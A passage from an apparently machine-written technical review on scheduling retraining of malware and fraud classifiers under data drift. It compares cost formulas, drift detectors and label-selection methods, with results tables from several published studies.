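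The slip is in the last step of the proof. The paper correctly shows that going from r to r + 1 retrainings can lower the summed error by at most L(T − r)². The last retraining in the cheapest schedule is the step from r − 1 to r, and it must save at least α. Therefore α ≤ L(T − r + 1)², and the limit should be

r ≤ T + 1 − √(α/L)

In the small case this gives 1.18, which allows one retraining. Even the corrected limit helps little in practice. For the $40,000 update over a year, with α = 0.04 and L = 0.02, it allows 11 retrainings, while the square-root formula gives about six.

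The paper's forecasting method is more useful. It uses a record of how earlier versions of the classifier performed on later data, with only 21 measurements in the main experiments. A linear regression predicts the error of any version in any period from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the recent change in the average features. Each prediction has an uncertainty range. The method then estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of waiting, including the decisions that would follow, and compares the 95th percentile of each. Using this pessimistic estimate gave lower costs than using the median on five of six datasets.

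Regol and colleagues tested the method over eight periods on seven datasets, each with ten values of α. The figures below combine the costs at all ten values. Lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Dataset | Forecasting | Best version of CARA | Best drift detector | Best schedule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 2.422 |
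| Artificial data, inputs drift | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.389 | 0.372 |
| Artificial data, correct labels drift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 | 0.0753 | 0.0627 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.635 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews on Yelp | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1298 | 0.1275 |
| Reviews of video games | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3217 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.753 | 3.737 | 2.497 |

Forecasting came first on six of the seven datasets, but its advantage varied widely. It was 18% on wildlife photographs, 5% on electricity prices, and less than 0.1% on fake reviews, the only dataset in which people were trying to deceive the classifier. Even the best schedule in hindsight was only 1.4% cheaper on fake reviews, so no method could have gained much.

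The forecasts also made the method retrain too rarely when retraining cost little. On electricity prices with α = 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

### Uncertain shifts and fixed budgets

When drift comes in jumps, the operator often doesn't know whether one has happened. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends retraining when

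P(shift) > cost of needless change / cost of staying stale

P(shift) is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the process behind the data has changed. The cost of needless change includes computing, engineers' time and the risk that the new version is worse. In Katz's example, this cost is $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. When a shift is certain, retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the next chance to retrain is ten days away, staying stale would cost $5,000, so a 20% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining now.

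The rule compares expected costs correctly only if an update costs the same whether or not a shift has happened, and removes all the damage when one has. The second condition will often fail in security, because there are few labelled examples of a new attack at first. If an update removes only half the damage, the required probability doubles, to 40% in this example.

Katz writes about business forecasts and reports no experiments. Applying the rule to malware would require a well-calibrated estimate of P(shift), which a drift detector's alarm does not provide by itself. The operator would need to know how often past alarms had coincided with a real loss of accuracy. Since malware changes all the time, "shift" would also have to be defined as a change large enough to do the assumed damage.

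An operator who cannot put a price on staying stale may still know how many updates the team can manage. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, start from that number. Their method tries to keep the average loss as low as possible while average spending on updates stays within a limit. It tracks overspending as a debt Q:

next Q = max(0, Q + cost of any update − allowance)

If an update costs λ and the allowance per period is λ̄, the method updates when

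V × expected gain > λQ + (λ² − 2λ̄λ)/2

V sets how much performance counts relative to the budget. Suppose λ is 1 and the allowance is 0.1, or one update every ten periods. With no debt, the right-hand side is 0.4. Immediately after an update, the debt is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 1.3, and it takes nine periods without updates to return to 0.4. The team can still make two updates close together, but the second needs a much larger expected gain.

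The researchers tested this on image classifiers with the same allowance of one update in ten periods, and simulated drift by replacing pictures from one source with pictures from others. On PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles, their method averaged 72.8% accuracy when changes came in bursts, compared with 65.1% for updates at fixed intervals. When changes came in slow waves, it averaged 67.0%, compared with 61.0%. On images of digits, the gain was about as large for bursts (77.6% against 69.8%) but much smaller for waves (65.0% against 63.5%).

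Their proof that spending stays within the limit in the long run assumes a perfect forecast of the gain from each update. In the experiments, they estimated the gain from how far the current loss was above its lowest past value and how fast it was rising, and spending still settled near the limit. However, Dasari (2026) found in *When to Retrain* that slow training and release can halve the number of updates a team gets from its update budget.

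### Unknown costs and unpriced labels

All of these methods except RCCDA require knowing how much an error matters compared with an update. Experience may be a poor guide to this for missed attacks. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 missed attacks cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010. An operator who has recorded 500 missed attacks has a 61% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, and in that case would estimate the average at $10. The square-root formula would then give a retraining interval ten times too long, and the monthly cost would be about five times the minimum.

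Regol and colleagues report that using the wrong α with their method raised costs by more than 1% only when α was far off. But they show this for only one dataset, the video game reviews, where even the worst drift detector came within 12% of the best schedule. Their measure of cost also includes errors that no retraining could have prevented, which makes any penalty look small as a percentage.

Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. That range is too narrow for attacks, but a wider one can still be useful. Under the square-root formula, if an error costs between $1 and $100, an operator who plans for $10 will pay at most 74% more than the minimum.

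The future rate of drift is just as hard to know. In tests by Chow and colleagues, the same detector's results depended heavily on the starting year. The square-root formula can tolerate an error in the estimated rate if the drift is steady. Neither the formula nor a forecast based on past periods protects against a new technique that attackers introduce a week after an update. An operator can prepare for that by reserving part of the budget for unscheduled updates.

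These calculations neglect the cost of labels even more than they neglect attacks. Liebman and colleagues include the cost of training samples, but not the cost of the labels needed to check whether a prediction model is still accurate. CARA and the forecasting method assume that a labelled dataset arrives every period at no extra cost. RCCDA could include labels in the cost of an update, but it also measures the current loss every period, and its budget excludes the labels this requires.

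Pricing labels separately is not difficult in the second of the two simple models. At the best interval, the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of B, so one more label a month lowers it by about error/(3B). With 100,000 cases a month and $10 per error, that label is worth about $370 a month to a team that has 100 and $17 to a team that has 1,000. The team should buy more until the value of another label falls to its price:

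| Price of a label | Labels to buy each month | Best interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5,000 | 0.50 months | 3.0% |
| $20 | 890 | 0.89 months | 5.3% |

In this model, the price of labels affects how many to buy much more than how often to retrain. If the price rises tenfold, the team should buy 82% fewer labels, but the best interval between retrainings less than doubles.

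## Is it better to retrain on a schedule or when drift is detected?

Retraining only after a drift alarm avoids many updates, but there is little evidence that alarms trigger retraining at better times than a fixed schedule does. In tests on Android malware, alarms cut the number of updates by 39% to 75%, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. None of those tests included a schedule with equally few updates. In a large comparison that gave every policy the same maximum number of updates, the schedule usually performed best.

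### Detectors that monitor errors

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the procedure that most of these detectors share. The classifier predicts a label, the correct label arrives, and the detector updates a running measure such as the error rate. When the measure passes a threshold, the classifier retrains on recent examples from a buffer. Some detectors also start monitoring the data more closely at a lower warning threshold.

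The simplest measure of drift is the share of errors among the latest predictions. In one experiment, Dasari retrained a classifier whenever it got more than 27% of the last 200 predictions wrong, which means at least 55 errors. That threshold was too close to the classifier's normal error rate of 23.8%, or about 48 errors in 200. If errors are independent, about one in eight sets of 200 predictions would contain 55 or more errors by chance. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay the response to real drift.

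The Page-Hinkley test adds up small declines that would not be alarming on their own. At each check, it subtracts the average of all earlier scores from the current score and adds the difference to a running sum. The sum can never rise above zero, so good periods don't build up credit against later bad ones. An alarm goes off when the sum falls below −λ, where λ is a threshold that the operator sets. With λ = 0.02, a series of quarterly accuracies might look like this:

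| Quarter | Accuracy | Average of earlier quarters | Difference | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.9075 | −0.0175 | −0.0275 |

The alarm goes off in quarter 5, although accuracy never dropped by more than one point from one quarter to the next. The test then starts again from zero.

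ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent results and tries out different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In the original version of the test, the difference has to exceed

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets how many false alarms the operator will accept. For a window of 500 results split in half and δ = 0.002, ε is 0.235. The error rate must therefore rise by more than 23 percentage points between the two halves before the alarm goes off. Longer windows can reveal smaller changes, but they take longer to fill.

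### Detectors that monitor only the inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares an old batch of files with a new one. It first converts the distance between any two files into a similarity, which is close to 1 for nearly identical files and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

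If both batches come from the same source, the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To judge whether a result is unusually large, the program mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result for each split. It raises an alarm if only a few random splits, for example 5%, give a result at least as large as the original.

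A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the files in one batch. The program then counts how many files in the next batch fall outside it. If 5 of 50 files were outside in the old batch and 15 of 50 are outside in the new one, the ratio of outside to inside files rises from 5/45 = 0.11 to 15/35 = 0.43. The program raises an alarm if the ratio changes by more than a threshold.

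Clustering detectors sort files into groups and measure how distinct the groups are. For each file, let a be the average distance to the other files in its group and b the average distance to the files in the nearest other group. The file's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

so a file with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The program averages these scores over batches 1 and 2 together, then over batches 2 and 3, and raises an alarm if the average has changed enough. Steady drift can escape this test, because each pair of batches may look much like the previous pair.

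### Missed changes and harmless ones

Drift detectors that monitor errors need correct and current labels. If 1% of files are malicious, detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80% takes about 10,000 labels per check. A drift detector like this can easily use more labels than the retraining it is supposed to avoid.

Detectors that monitor only the inputs need no labels to raise an alarm, but they can miss harmful changes. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) points out that these detectors can detect a change in the features but not in the relation between features and label. For example, the AnserverBot malware uses benign-looking package names, which such a detector would miss if those names were just as common as before.

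Input changes can also be harmless. Dasari examined about 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly between the earlier and the later half, yet the classifier did not consistently get worse. An alarm based on the features would have triggered updates with little benefit. ADWIN, which monitors errors instead, used up its whole allowance of updates on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, before the drift that the experiment was meant to test. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud.

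Whether a detector finds drift also depends on which examples it compares. Suppose a feature rises steadily from 0 to 10 within a window. A detector that compares the two halves finds averages of 2.5 and 7.5, so it measures a change of 5 instead of 10. The best place to split the data depends on when the drift happened, which the detector is supposed to determine. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the window dilemma.

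Operators seldom learn whether an alarm was right, because nobody records when real drift occurs. Researchers therefore often judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it retrains. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* warned that this is misleading, because even a detector that does not detect change can improve accuracy. Gower-Winter and colleagues cite later evidence that detectors that raise more alarms tend to score better, up to a point. Consecutive examples often resemble one another, so a classifier benefits from fresh data even without drift. A fair test therefore has to compare the detector with a schedule that retrains the same number of times.

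### Three Android detectors over seven years

*Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2023) tested drift alarms on three detectors, Drebin, MaMaDroid and DroidDet. DroidDet's features include the permissions an app requests and the Android functions its code calls. The study trained each detector on apps from 2012 and tested it on 28 quarters from 2013 to 2019, each with 300 benign and 30 malicious apps. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign apps that the detector lets through, so guessing would score 0.50.

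Retraining the detectors every quarter took 28 updates. Retraining them only when a Page-Hinkley test with a threshold of 0.02 signaled drift took seven updates for Drebin, eight for DroidDet and seven for MaMaDroid, but balanced accuracy was 2.3% lower on average. Drebin, for example, scored 0.85 with drift detection and 0.88 with the schedule. Both policies did much better than leaving the detectors unchanged.

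Retraining only when an alarm sounded reduced the number of training runs but not the number of labels. To calculate balanced accuracy each quarter, the drift test used the correct labels of all that quarter's 330 apps, or 9,240 labels over the seven years. Retraining on a schedule needed no more than that. Molina-Coronado and colleagues write that fewer updates reduce the need for labels, but that would be true only if the alarm could work without labels.

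Many of the alarms may also have been due to chance. With only 30 malicious apps per quarter, two additional misses lower balanced accuracy by 3.3 points, which is more than the threshold. Even if a detector's chance of catching malware stayed at 80% and its chance of wrongly flagging a benign app stayed at 7%, a rough calculation suggests that sampling noise would set off seven to nine alarms in 28 quarters, about as many as the study observed. The unchanged detectors did decay, so some of the alarms were probably justified. But the result would also make sense if updating every three or four quarters were nearly as good as updating every quarter, regardless of when the updates happened. The study did not test such a schedule.

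Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested separately how performance depends on the share of new apps that people label. All the detectors in this test retrained every quarter. These are the average balanced accuracies of the three:

| Apps chosen for labelling | 15% labelled | 45% labelled | 70% labelled | 100% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| One representative of each unusual group | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | – |
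| Chosen by HICL, a neural network that compares apps | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| Those the detector is least certain about | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| Chosen by CADE, an earlier neural network | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | – |

The method in the second row labels one app from a group of near-duplicates and copies the label to the others. With fewer than half of the labels, three of the four methods scored within a point of full labelling. The choice of apps also matters. Training only on the latest 100 apps required labels for about 30% of new apps and scored 0.70. The best methods scored higher with labels for 15%.

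The researchers also combined alarms with selective labelling, and the representatives method scored 0.81 with seven or eight updates per detector. The alarm still used labels for every app, so the result doesn't show that an operator can reduce both updates and labels.

The Page-Hinkley alarm can also miss a detector that is consistently bad, because it compares the detector's performance with its own past average. In the combined test, MaMaDroid trained on only the latest 100 apps had an average balanced accuracy of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, but the alarm triggered just one update in seven years. Operators should also set a minimum acceptable level of performance.

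### Alarms that need no labels

*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) tested a drift alarm based on silhouette scores. The study took more than 23,000 samples from five families of Android malware and sorted each family by date into batches of 50. The classifiers had to distinguish one family from another, not malware from benign apps. "Periodic" retraining meant training a new model on every batch.

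With an alarm threshold of 0.05, Mishra and Stamp trained 256 models instead of 423, or 39% fewer, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. The reduction ranged from 31% for the family Malap to 49% for Boxer, and even for Boxer the alarm went off at about every second batch. They chose the threshold after preliminary experiments.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They used the same five families, all 20 ordered pairs of them, four types of classifier and three types of alarm. Each model trained on 30 samples from the family that was drifting and 30 from the other, whose samples stayed the same throughout. These are the results for the classifier that did best with periodic retraining, a small neural network:

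| Policy | Accuracy | Updates saved compared with periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | all |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | about 58% |
| One-class support vector machine alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |
| MMD alarm | 93.8% | about 69% |
| Periodic retraining, every batch | 96.7% | none |

The researchers chose the alarm settings with hindsight. They tried 540 settings for the support vector machine, 240 for clustering and 100 for MMD. For each pair of families and each classifier, they found the settings with the best combinations of accuracy and savings on the test data, and chose one near the middle of that range. The study reports that many settings for clustering and the support vector machine did not detect drift adequately, so an operator, who would have to choose before seeing the results, could easily pick a bad one.

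Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned every classifier on its test data, which probably helped the periodic policy. They call the result an "oracle-style upper bound". Under periodic retraining, each model classified only the batch whose test samples had guided its tuning, while many models under the alarm policies also had to classify later batches. The two uses of hindsight bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the study does not show which bias is larger.

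In these experiments, fewer updates meant fewer training labels because each update used only the current batch's labels. But each batch contained a single known malware family. In ordinary traffic, an operator would have to label the files or rely on another classifier to sort them by family. Without sorting, changes in benign apps and in the mix of families could hide a change in one family. The experiments show that an unlabelled test can detect changes in the features of a single malware family, but how well such alarms work on mixed traffic remains open.

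### When every policy has the same limit

Dasari asked how best to use a limited number of updates. The study's 3,933 runs compared retraining on a schedule, when error passed a fixed threshold, when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm, and never, with a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 updates per run. The data came from a simulation, from normal and malicious network traffic (LUFlow) and from repaid and unpaid loans (LendingClub). Each update took effect after a delay for training and release, and the old version stayed in use until then.

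The simulated streams had 10,000 examples, with drift starting halfway. It was either abrupt, gradual over 1,000 examples, or recurring, with two situations alternating every 1,000 examples. The table gives the average accuracy after the start of drift for classifiers that stayed frozen between updates:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
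| Fixed error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat ADWIN by 9 points under abrupt drift and by 16 under gradual drift. The error threshold was 4 points better than the schedule under recurring drift, but the difference was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average on both real datasets. It reached 84% on network traffic, compared with 76% for the error threshold and 71% for ADWIN.

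The error threshold failed because it wasted updates on noise. As the calculation above shows, the alarm level was only about one standard deviation above the normal number of errors. With a short release delay, the policy made an average of 11.7 updates before the drift and none after it, so its accuracy under abrupt drift was 49%, about the same as without retraining.

ADWIN had the opposite problem and left most of its updates unused under gradual drift, probably because the error rate changed too little within any one window. Dasari used a window of 500 results and δ = 0.002. Under ADWIN's formula, the error rates in the two halves of the window then had to differ by more than 23 percentage points for it to detect drift. Without retraining, the error rate rose from about 24% to 50%, which was just enough to detect when the rise was abrupt. When it was spread over 1,000 examples, the two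 halves of any window differed by only about 7 points.

With the longest release delay in the main comparison, an update took effect 520 examples after it began, and no other update could start in the meantime. A schedule with an interval of 500 examples therefore missed every second update, but it lost less than one point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual drift. ADWIN made only 23% of its permitted updates, partly because some alarms came while an update was already under way. The error threshold improved from 49% to 72% under abrupt drift because the delay stopped it from using up all its updates early. A minimum waiting time between updates would have had the same benefit without keeping an outdated classifier in use for longer.

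Gower-Winter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 11 data streams on subjects such as electricity prices, weather and insects. They compared random forests, which combine many decision trees, retrained at fixed intervals with forests that learn from each example as it arrives. When all the methods could update only at the same fixed intervals, a forest retrained from scratch was more accurate on every stream than the others, which included an adaptive forest with built-in drift detectors. None of the streams concerned malware, spam or fraud.

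### Classifiers that learn continuously

Dasari's results so far are all for classifiers that stay frozen between full retrainings, but a classifier can also adjust its parameters slightly after every labelled example. When Dasari allowed this, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. On the simulated data, average accuracy after drift began was 77.1% with the schedule, 77.2% with either alarm and 77.4% with no full retraining at all. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. Even a release delay of 2,050 examples had no noticeable effect, because the classifier in use kept learning until it was replaced.

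This result is less attractive for malware than it looks. The experiment provided the correct label for every example immediately after the prediction, whereas a malware team would have to learn from error-prone early antivirus verdicts or wait for better ones. The classifier was also a simple linear model. A deep neural network may react differently to many small updates, and some widely used classifiers, such as ordinary random forests, have no standard way to make them.

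Continuous learning can also prevent error alarms from working. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) ran the Page-Hinkley test on 1,080 simulated drifts in financial data. The test detected 932 of them when it monitored a decision tree that adapts slowly, but none when it monitored an adaptive random forest. The forest learned so quickly that its errors became rare again before the test's running sum reached the alarm threshold.

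This made some large changes harder to detect than smaller ones. In another simulation, a similar test detected 92% of drifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. ADWIN, which compares averages and doesn't need errors to build up, still detected 1,063 of the 1,080 financial drifts. A missed alarm does little harm if the classifier has already recovered. But security analysts may also want to know when a new kind of attack has begun, and they couldn't rely on an alarm that misses large changes.

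### Why the studies disagree

The malware studies and Dasari measured different things. In the malware studies, the schedule retrained at every opportunity and the alarms could only skip some of those updates, so Mishra and Stamp did not expect any alarm to beat the schedule. They measured how much accuracy an operator loses by skipping updates and found that the loss is very small. Dasari gave all policies the same maximum number of updates and compared how well each policy timed them. These results can both be true. If seven updates are almost as good as 28, seven evenly spaced ones may be as good as seven triggered by alarms.

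The studies also treat cost differently. The alarms of Molina-Coronado and colleagues saved about three quarters of the computing and the work of releasing new versions, but no expert labelling time. Alarms based on inputs could save labels, but so far researchers have tested them on malware already sorted into families.

The thresholds matter at least as much. Molina-Coronado and colleagues compared thresholds from 0.02 to 0.05 on the same seven years of data that they used for the main test, though the choice made little difference. Berruz Chungata and colleagues selected settings separately for every task. Dasari instead set the thresholds on examples of abrupt drift, then applied them to other streams and other kinds of drift. An operator is in a similar position, since next year's drift may not resemble last year's. However, one of Dasari's alarms went off at normal levels of noise,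 and the other could barely detect a doubling of the error rate. The study shows that badly set alarms can be worse than a schedule, but alarms with better settings might have done well. RCCDA, the method that counts updates over its limit against later ones, did beat fixed intervals on images with the same average number of updates.

Dasari's simulated changes were also harsher than typical malware drift. On network traffic, the frozen classifier's accuracy fell to 29%, well below chance, which suggests that the drift reversed much of what the classifier had learned. In the LAMDA collection, even an outdated classifier ranked malicious apps above benign ones about three quarters of the time.

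Results from IT operations are just as mixed. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023), three drift detectors triggered retraining of a neural network on hard-disk data only 4, 7 and 10 times, far less often than the schedule did. The study rates retraining when drift is detected among the most cost-effective policies. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) found that both approaches led to similar precision, but periodic retraining caught more of the anomalies.

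An operator can settle the question for a particular classifier by replaying old data. If the drift alarm would have triggered seven updates, the operator should compare them with seven evenly spaced ones. The replay should use only labels that were available at the time, and the operator should set the alarm's threshold using data from before the comparison period.

### Adding alarms to a schedule

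A team can also retrain on a schedule and make an extra update when a drift alarm goes off. Dasari suggests this combination for future research, and it seems no published study has tested it against either policy alone. Simple arithmetic shows when it is likely to help.

If a team retrains on a schedule, a drift alarm can only make the next update happen sooner. Suppose abrupt drift begins at a random time, the detector needs two weeks of data to raise an alarm, and the scheduled update would have enough examples of the new attack to learn from. The alarm then brings the update forward by an average of only about four days on a monthly schedule, but about five and a half months on a yearly one. Alarms are therefore most useful to teams that retrain rarely. A team that retrains every month has little to gain unless its detector is very fast or a few days of missed attacks are very harmful.

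A team can reserve some updates for alarms at fairly low cost. Lengthening its best retraining interval by a third would free a quarter of its updates. Under the square-root formula for update costs, this raises total costs by about 4% if drift is steady and the reserve goes unused, or by about 17% if false alarms use up the whole reserve and those updates bring no benefit. Limiting the number of extra updates and setting a minimum wait between them would prevent the kind of waste that ruined Dasari's error threshold.

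A drift alarm can prompt a check of the classifier before the team decides whether to update it. A detector that monitors only the inputs needs no labels, so it can run all the time. When it raises an alarm, experts check a sample of the unfamiliar files, and the team makes an extra update only if the classifier has got many of them wrong. This filters out harmless changes and requires only a modest number of labels, but it misses attacks that leave the inputs looking normal. The regular updates should continue even when there are no alarms, particularly because attackers may learn to avoid triggering the detector.

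## Which examples should be labelled when only a few can be?

In tests on malware, labelling a well-chosen tenth of the new files worked almost as well as labelling all of them. When only one in a hundred was labelled, the selection method mattered much more, and some methods left the classifier worse than no retraining would have. Most methods favour files with uncertain scores, so they tend to pass over new malware that the classifier scores as clearly harmless.

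### Five files and two labels

Suppose a classifier gives five new files the malware scores below, and the experts have time to label two of them.

| Malware score | Distance from 0.5 | Entropy (bits) | Gap between score and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

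Uncertainty sampling picks the files with scores closest to 0.5, here 0.51 and 0.45. Their labels are useful because a small change in the classifier can change how it classifies them. But if the file that scored 0.02 belongs to a new malware family, no expert will look at it, and the next version of the classifier will learn nothing about that family. If later members also score 0.02, nobody will check them either. Some researchers replace distance from 0.5 with entropy, which is highest when both labels are equally likely. With only two classes, both measures rank the files the same way.

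Random choice gives the 0.02 file a 40% chance of being labelled in this example. Real budgets are smaller. If experts label a random 1% of files, they have a 63% chance of labelling at least one of 100 files from a new family, but about a 10% chance if the family has only ten files.

Other rules select for variety. CoreSet ignores the scores and picks the file that differs most from every labelled one. It then treats that file as labelled and repeats the search, so it avoids picking two near-copies. It might well pick the 0.02 file first, but it is just as likely to pick a harmless program with odd features.

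BADGE and CLUE combine variety with uncertainty. BADGE multiplies each file's features by the gap between its score and the verdict (0 for benign, 1 for malicious), then picks files whose results are far apart. Files with confident scores have small gaps, so their results cluster near zero. BADGE picks few files from that cluster, and it is unlikely to pick the 0.02 file from among the thousands of harmless ones there. CLUE sorts files into groups, weighting each file by its entropy, and picks the file nearest the centre of each group. The 0.02 file has about a seventh of the weight of the 0.51 file.

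Another approach looks for files that are far from all known classes. CADE, a system from 2021, trains a neural network to place files of the same class close together. It then divides a new file's distance from the nearest class centre by the usual spread of that class. A file 6 units from the centre scores 6 if the spread is 1, but only 2 if the spread is 3. This can reveal a new family even when its malware score is 0.02, unless the network places the family among the benign files.

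### What a good choice is worth

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* compared these rules, except CADE, on 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. A random forest started with one month of labelled files, and each monthly update added the newly labelled ones. The table gives the average F1 score with the false positive rate held at 1%. The static model scored 0.663, and full labelling scored 0.914.

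| Rule | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| Random | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| CLUE | 0.713 | 0.768 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 0.683 | 0.714 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
| CoreSet | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.821 |

With 10% of the labels, BADGE closed 96% of the gap between the static model and full labelling. Random choice closed 80% of it, so most of the benefit came from having fresh labels at all. With 1% and 2% of the labels, random choice was far better than uncertainty sampling, and CoreSet did worse than no retraining. The study attributes this to very small batches, which can consist mostly of outliers or of one class and so distort the classifier.

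The stream averaged 62,500 files a month, so labelling 10% means reviewing roughly 6,000 files a month, or 200 a day. A team that could review 80 a day, the figure in the simulation by Miller and colleagues, would cover just under 4%. In this test, BADGE would score somewhere between 0.82 and 0.87 with that many labels.

The Android stream was much smaller, with 137,500 apps over ten quarters, so 1% was about 140 apps a quarter. With a linear classifier, the static model scored 0.800 and full labelling 0.854. With 1% of apps labelled, BADGE reached 0.829 and uncertainty sampling 0.809, while random choice scored 0.785, below the static model. Random choice probably did worse here than on the Windows files because only a tenth of the apps were malicious, compared with about half of the Windows files, so 140 random labels would include about 14 pieces of malware. With 10% labelled, BADGE scored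 0.863, slightly above full labelling.

According to the paper, the Android training data runs to 2021, but the test data starts in January 2020. Unless this is a misprint, the static model was trained on apps from the test period, which would make its decay look smaller than it was.

Small differences between rules mean little. The study tested three versions of uncertainty sampling that must rank files identically when there are two classes, yet their F1 scores ranged from 0.763 to 0.785 with a random forest and 1% of the Android labels. That two-point spread can only come from chance or from details such as how the program breaks ties. BADGE's lead over random choice with 1% of the Windows labels was smaller than this spread.

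### Comparing new apps with labelled ones

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) proposed a way to find new malware families that uncertainty sampling misses. The authors had noticed that CADE struggles when most apps are benign. CADE's network is trained to separate malware families from each other as much as it separates malware from benign apps, so it won't necessarily place a new family near other malware. When they trained such a network on two families and tested it on a third, admogo, half of the admogo apps landed in or near the benign region.

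Their own network learns degrees of similarity. For two apps at distance d, the penalty during training is

- d, if both belong to the same malware family
- max(0, d − m), if both are benign, or both are malicious but from different families
- max(0, 2m − d), if one is malicious and the other benign

where m is a fixed distance. Training therefore packs each family tightly, keeps all malware loosely together and pushes benign apps away from it.

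To choose apps for labelling, the program treats its prediction for each new app as correct and computes the penalty against the nearest labelled apps. Suppose m is 1 and the prediction is "benign", but the app lies 1.2 from its benign neighbours and 0.4 from malicious ones. The penalty is (1.2 − 1) + (2 − 0.4) = 1.8, which is high because the app is much closer to malicious apps than to benign ones. The program adds a term for the classifier's ordinary uncertainty and sends the apps with the highest totals to experts.

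Chen, Ding and Wagner tested this on about 320,000 Android apps from 2012–2018 and 100,000 from 2019–2021, a tenth of them malicious. They trained on the first year of each set, used the next six months to choose settings, and then retrained every month. The table compares the method's F1 score with that of a linear classifier that used uncertainty sampling, usually the best of the older methods:

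| Labels a month | New method, 2013–18 | Linear classifier, 2013–18 | New method, 2020–21 | Linear classifier, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.634 |
| 100 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.801 | 0.683 |
| 200 | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.702 |
| 400 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.741 |

On the older apps, a classifier that nobody updated missed 38% of the malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the linear classifier missed 14% and the new method 9%.

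The best-known claim for the new method is an eightfold reduction in labels, because it passed an F1 score of 0.89 with 50 labels a month while the older methods needed 400. The size of that reduction depends heavily on the target score. The linear classifier improved so little with extra labels that a gap of 1.5 points at 50 labels becomes an eightfold difference in the number of labels needed. With a target of 0.88, the linear classifier would have needed only 100 labels a month. The new method also requires more information in each label, since the expert has to name the malware family.

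Much of the improvement came from switching to the new network rather than from changing which apps the experts labelled. At 200 labels a month, the linear classifier scored 0.885, the new network with ordinary uncertainty sampling scored 0.915, and the full method scored 0.927. Part of the network's gain may come from training each version from the previous one instead of from scratch, which gives recent examples more influence.

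The choice of apps to label mattered most when a new malware family appeared. In June 2014, both classifiers missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up 47% of all missed malware that month. The new method picked some Mecor apps for labelling, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 within a month. Uncertainty sampling picked none, and the linear classifier's score stayed low for the rest of the year.

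### Withholding a verdict

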